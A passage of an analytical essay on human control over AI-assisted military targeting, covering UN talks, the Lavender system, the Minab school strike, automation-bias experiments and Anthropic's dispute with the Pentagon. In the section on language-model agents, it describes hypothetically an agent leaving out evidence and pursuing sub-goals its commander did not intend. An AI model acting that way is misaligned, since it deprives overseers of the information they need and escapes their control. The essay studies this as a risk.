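The agreement also hides a disagreement about the legal effect of its wording. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", according to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting. The Red Cross also thinks that human control over a weapon's effects follows from existing law, but it infers strict limits from this, and Türkiye does not. Governments that accept the same phrase could therefore still disagree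 about whether a particular launch was legal.

### Two more years

The experts' report is not binding, and the review conference in November had to decide what should happen next. By then, 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its members. Austria said another mandate merely to discuss the weapons would not resolve the remaining issues. South Africa called for "a clear negotiating mandate".

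The majority is larger in the UN General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a resolution. In December 2025, the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution affirming that human rights law, as well as the laws of war, applies to these weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in one of the Assembly's committees to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross.

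Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said that human control was important for ensuring compliance with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Under that approach, a state could call almost any arrangement human control, and other governments would have no agreed standard on which to base an objection.

The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking". It wanted states to spend several more years working out how existing law applies to the weapons and what they should do to comply, and to share voluntarily what they already do. It did not ask for a treaty in its September statement. Both the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement at the November conference, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international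 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

The conference ended in the early hours of November 21 with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate instead gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Anews reports that the mandate could still lead to a binding protocol, as the UN's disarmament chief emphasised. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

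A binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, and the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out. A non-binding text could attract more of those states, but a government could ignore it without breaking the law. Either could be useful if it specified what a commander has to do. For example, the experts could decide whether an officer who sets a limit of two civilian deaths at dawn must reassess the attack before the munition hits a truck beside a market at noon.

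## Whether a person who approves a strike is exercising judgement

Suppose an officer's screen shows a photograph of a truck, its location and a score of 94%, with two buttons marked "approve" and "reject". If she presses "approve", a missile destroys the truck. Decision-support software like this leaves the final decision to her. But if she would have approved whatever appeared on the screen, she has not judged whether to attack the truck.

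To make that judgement, she needs at least:

- information about the target, including anything that counts against attacking it
- enough understanding of the software to know what the 94% means and what mistakes it tends to make
- time to think about both
- authority to refuse without risking punishment
- real alternatives, such as waiting, sending a drone for another look, or leaving the truck alone

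The officer may have all of these and still not use them, but an army could test whether she does. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. An army could add some farm trucks to the officer's queue, with the missile disconnected. If she approves strikes on most of them, her approval is not protecting farmers.

### Twenty seconds per target

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes approvals that would probably fail this test. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza told Abraham about a system called Lavender, which learned the characteristics of known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

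At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. The number depended on where the army set the threshold. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when it ran out of targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days.

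The check made sense because the army believed that the militant groups had no women in their armed wings. But it could catch only some mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on the list were not militants, and three of those ten were women. The check would remove the three women and leave the seven men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check would usually miss these mistakes.

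The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it uses no AI to identify militants or predict who is one. The table compares both accounts with the five things that judgement requires.

| What the officer needs | According to the officers | According to the army |
|---|---|---|
| Information | They did not have to look at the raw intelligence | Analysts must examine each target independently |
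| Understanding | They knew the error rate but not why Lavender had marked a person | There is no AI prediction to understand |
| Time | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | Its response gives no figure |
| Authority to refuse | The army asked them to treat Lavender's output much like an order | Analysts must verify that a target meets the legal definitions |
| Alternatives | Superiors shouted at them to produce more targets | Commanders assess each strike and reject those with excessive civilian harm |

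Some of the conflict may arise because the army mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. But they also disagree about what the software does. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the important decision was made higher up the chain of command, but no more carefully. If the officers' account is accurate, B.'s commanders had judged the whole list at once, by accepting that about one person in ten on it would not be a militant, and B. himself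 did not judge whether anyone was.

B. also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Arkin similarly argues that machines could behave better because they feel no anger. But B. added that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". The software's lack of emotion may have helped people kill when they would otherwise have hesitated.

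### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, and officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry say an American strike hit the school. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

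The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

The main targeting database reportedly still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, because the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify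 old intelligence.

The role of AI is more controversial. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs to help staff choose and manage targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

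Palantir could be right and Maven could still have contributed. Staff working without Maven would have found the same false entry in the database. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped reduce much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of more than one every 90 seconds. Software that works as intended can make this pace possible, which leaves people less time to look at a recent photograph.

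The condition missing at Minab was mainly information. An officer with an hour to spare and complete freedom to refuse would probably still have approved an attack on a "Revolutionary Guard facility" if that was the only description in the file. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for newer evidence.

### What experiments have found

Many critics expect people to defer to machines. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves, can lead to deaths. So can the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Kahn and colleagues say that when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

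In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The comparison group came from a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested.

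In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

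This is encouraging, but the civilians scored only 52% in practice, about the same as guessing, while the cadets scored 77%. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, and the adjustment may not have fully removed this difference. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably far too high. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and the AI advised them in about 44% of those rounds, or roughly 519 trials. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to count cadets who were already right, and had no reason to switch, as having rejected the AI's advice.

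*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic task. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says they found no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because this is a single study.

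The experiments are good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to machines. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise concluded from realistic simulations that people may sometimes ignore a decision-support tool's data. But people can trust software less than they trust an analyst and still trust it too much. Suppose only 20 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 60 when an analyst recommends them but 50 when software does. The officers show algorithm aversion, but they should have rejected at least 30 of the 50 strikes they approved on the software's recommendation.

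The experiments also did not reproduce the pressure that the Lavender officers described. A soldier with no automation bias could spend 20 seconds on each target because his superiors told him to. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an army's procedures can make people rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, and that this would be a failure of the organisation rather than a bias in the operator.

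The West Point experiment also tested only whether people followed bad advice. It couldn't test whether they would overlook a danger because the software raised no alarm, which is the mistake officials describe at Central Command.

### When the software chooses the evidence

The philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a newer kind of software, the language-model agent, could make the final approval of a strike nearly irrelevant. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools and a memory so that it can plan a task, act, look at the results and try again.

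Armies want such agents partly for data fusion, the combining of drone video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. For example, a commander might ask the agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could send a drone to look again, attribute two conflicting speed readings to the same truck, and detect a colour matching the hostage's clothes in footage from three cameras. Older systems needed someone to program most of these steps beforehand.

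Davidovic's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For people to exercise judgement over a strike, their judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation of why it happened.
2. Why an army hits one target and not another depends largely on how someone gathered and interpreted the data.
3. When an agent does this work, it takes the initiative about what evidence to seek and when to ask a person, and it interprets both the evidence and its instructions.
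4. So human judgement explains little about that part of the process.
5. A person who approves the strike at the end judges only the evidence that the agent selected, so the approval does not restore what is missing.

Davidovic compares the person who approves the strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. She charges an innocent man. She made the final decision, but the officer's omission best explains the mistake.

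The comparison is good, and the Minab strike shows that it applies even without language models. Whoever approved that strike apparently lacked the analyst's note from 2019, just as the prosecutor lacked the video. Commanders have always relied on scouts and analysts to choose what information reaches them. An agent makes the approving officer's position worse mainly if it works too fast to be questioned, or if nobody can find out why it left something out. Davidovic is more clearly right that it removes the judgement of the analysts who used to do this work.

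An officer could exercise more judgement by asking the agent for the strongest evidence against the strike and for the original images, much as a prosecutor can ask whether a suspect has an alibi. Asking would take time, and the agent might still leave something out, but a second team with its own access to the raw data could check a random sample of the agent's recommendations.

Davidovic may also understate how much the commander's orders explain what is struck. If the commander tells the agent to look for trucks carrying shells, and it finds one, her order is a large part of why the missile hits that truck. Davidovic replies that the agent breaks an order into smaller goals and revises them as the situation changes, so it may pursue something the commander did not intend. That is a serious risk for a vague order such as "maintain air superiority", but a much smaller one for an order to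 destroy a particular bridge.

The argument is partly a forecast, since Davidovic acknowledges it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. The forecast is reasonable, because the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes plans to develop agents for uses from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Davidovic considers a ban on using agents for this work unrealistic, and thinks governments should stop treating human approval as their main safeguard and invest more in testing, oversight and fixed limits.

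### Blaming the person who approved

When the innocent man goes free, people will probably blame the prosecutor first, because she signed the charge. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Davidovic cites, calls the operator's position in such a system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure that managers or designers caused.

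Blaming the operator is unfair if she could not have prevented the failure. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, lists the usual conditions for blame. A person must be able to decide freely, know enough to decide, and be in a position to foresee the consequences. An officer who saw only the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" and could not open a newer image would not meet these conditions. If she could easily have opened a recent picture of the football field and had time to look, she was negligent. The Pentagon has not published what the officers who approved the Minab strike could see.

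Adding people to the process may not help. Many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). If each of them assumed a colleague or Maven had checked the site, several layers of review could have provided less protection than one person who knew she was responsible for checking it.

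An operator under pressure can still deserve some blame. B. knew that about one target in ten was a mistake and went on approving dozens a day. Another of Abraham's sources said that, because the number of attacks had fallen, he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a system that tracked targets to their homes. He said later that it seemed like a serious decision. But the commanders who reportedly approved the 20-second checks and demanded more targets are more to blame than either of them, because they set the conditions for thousands of approvals.

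An army that expects an operator to catch errors should have to show that she can. If tests show that she can't, leaving her in the process mainly protects her superiors. It would be more honest to remove the approval step and hold the people who authorised the system responsible for its mistakes, though the public might then be less willing to accept the system.

### Judging in advance

An officer who won't have time to judge each target properly could do her thinking beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Before an operation, commanders would work through a weapon's likely decisions with experts and record what it is allowed to do. Simulations would slow down actions that take milliseconds and speed up ocean crossings that take months, so that people could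 follow a weapon's behaviour.

Simulation is a sensible way to prepare. A captain who has seen how her ship's gun responds to 500 simulated attacks, some of which turn out to be airliners off course, understands what she is authorising far better than one who has only read the manual. The method suits the radar stations and submarines for which Burri would allow autonomous weapons.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, though. A patient makes choices about her own body and bears the consequences if she chooses badly, whereas a commander decides what may happen to other people. Doctors can also ask a patient's family what she would have wanted when her directive does not cover a situation, but a weapon that has lost contact with its commander cannot get further guidance.

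The use of Lavender shows how badly judgement made in advance can go. According to the officers, commanders decided beforehand that 90% accuracy was good enough and that killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable in an attack on a junior militant. They also changed these limits when they wanted more targets. B. said that when the limit on civilian deaths fell to five, attacking became very difficult, and the army raised the limit again. A limit set in advance protects civilians only if it is reasonable and somebody keeps to it when it becomes inconvenient.

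Limits on place and target type would not have saved the school either, because the missiles hit a building that was on the approved list with a description years out of date. A limit on the age of the evidence would have been more useful. For instance, an army could require the software to block any attack on a building unless someone had examined an image of it from the past month. Such a rule might have saved the children in Minab, provided commanders could not bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the warnings.

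Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks that at some point their judgement is too far from the outcome to explain it. Whether a strike reaches that point depends on the kind of limits the commander sets. Ordinary code can enforce a boundary on a map or a six-hour time limit, however a language model interprets its orders. But an instruction to avoid places where civilians gather needs interpretation, so an agent that follows it is exercising much of the judgement that the commander was supposed to exercise in advance.

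### The pressure to remove people

Armies have strong reasons to reduce the human role even where it works well. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Abraham reports that in a 2021 book, the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 described people as a "bottleneck" because they could not produce enough targets each day.

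Some situations give people a better reason to decide quickly than others. A ship's crew has little time to respond to an incoming missile, but the school in Minab had stood behind its wall for about nine years. Commanders may have had good reasons to attack quickly on the first day, such as destroying missile launchers before Iran could move them, but a building would still have been there the next day. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when an army measures success by how fast and how often it attacks.

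Shereshevsky thinks the number of lawful targets that software can find is a greater danger than automation bias. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back because they lacked the capacity to attack every target. Shereshevsky imagines analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and software that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Even if officers judged every strike correctly, the result could be far more destruction than anyone would have chosen. When officers approve targets one at a time, nobody has the job of asking whether the army should attack so many.

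Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest either setting stricter limits on civilian harm when software helps select targets or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would give the person approving strikes a reason to reject some lawful ones. But Shereshevsky admits that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

Jamming creates a different kind of pressure. If an enemy cuts a drone's radio link, no operator can approve a strike, and a drone that needs approval has to turn back or crash. An army losing most of its drones this way will be tempted to let them look for new targets on their own, not just finish attacks an operator has already ordered.

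A company that supplies the software may also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wanted assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

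The government has a reasonable argument that an elected administration, not a private company, should decide how the country fights. But this doesn't show that a company must sell its software for every purpose. An engineer who knows how often a model makes mistakes may be right that it is not fit to choose whom to kill.

The ban Anthropic sought on using Claude in autonomous weapons would not have covered decision-support software such as Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike on the school in Minab. According to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.
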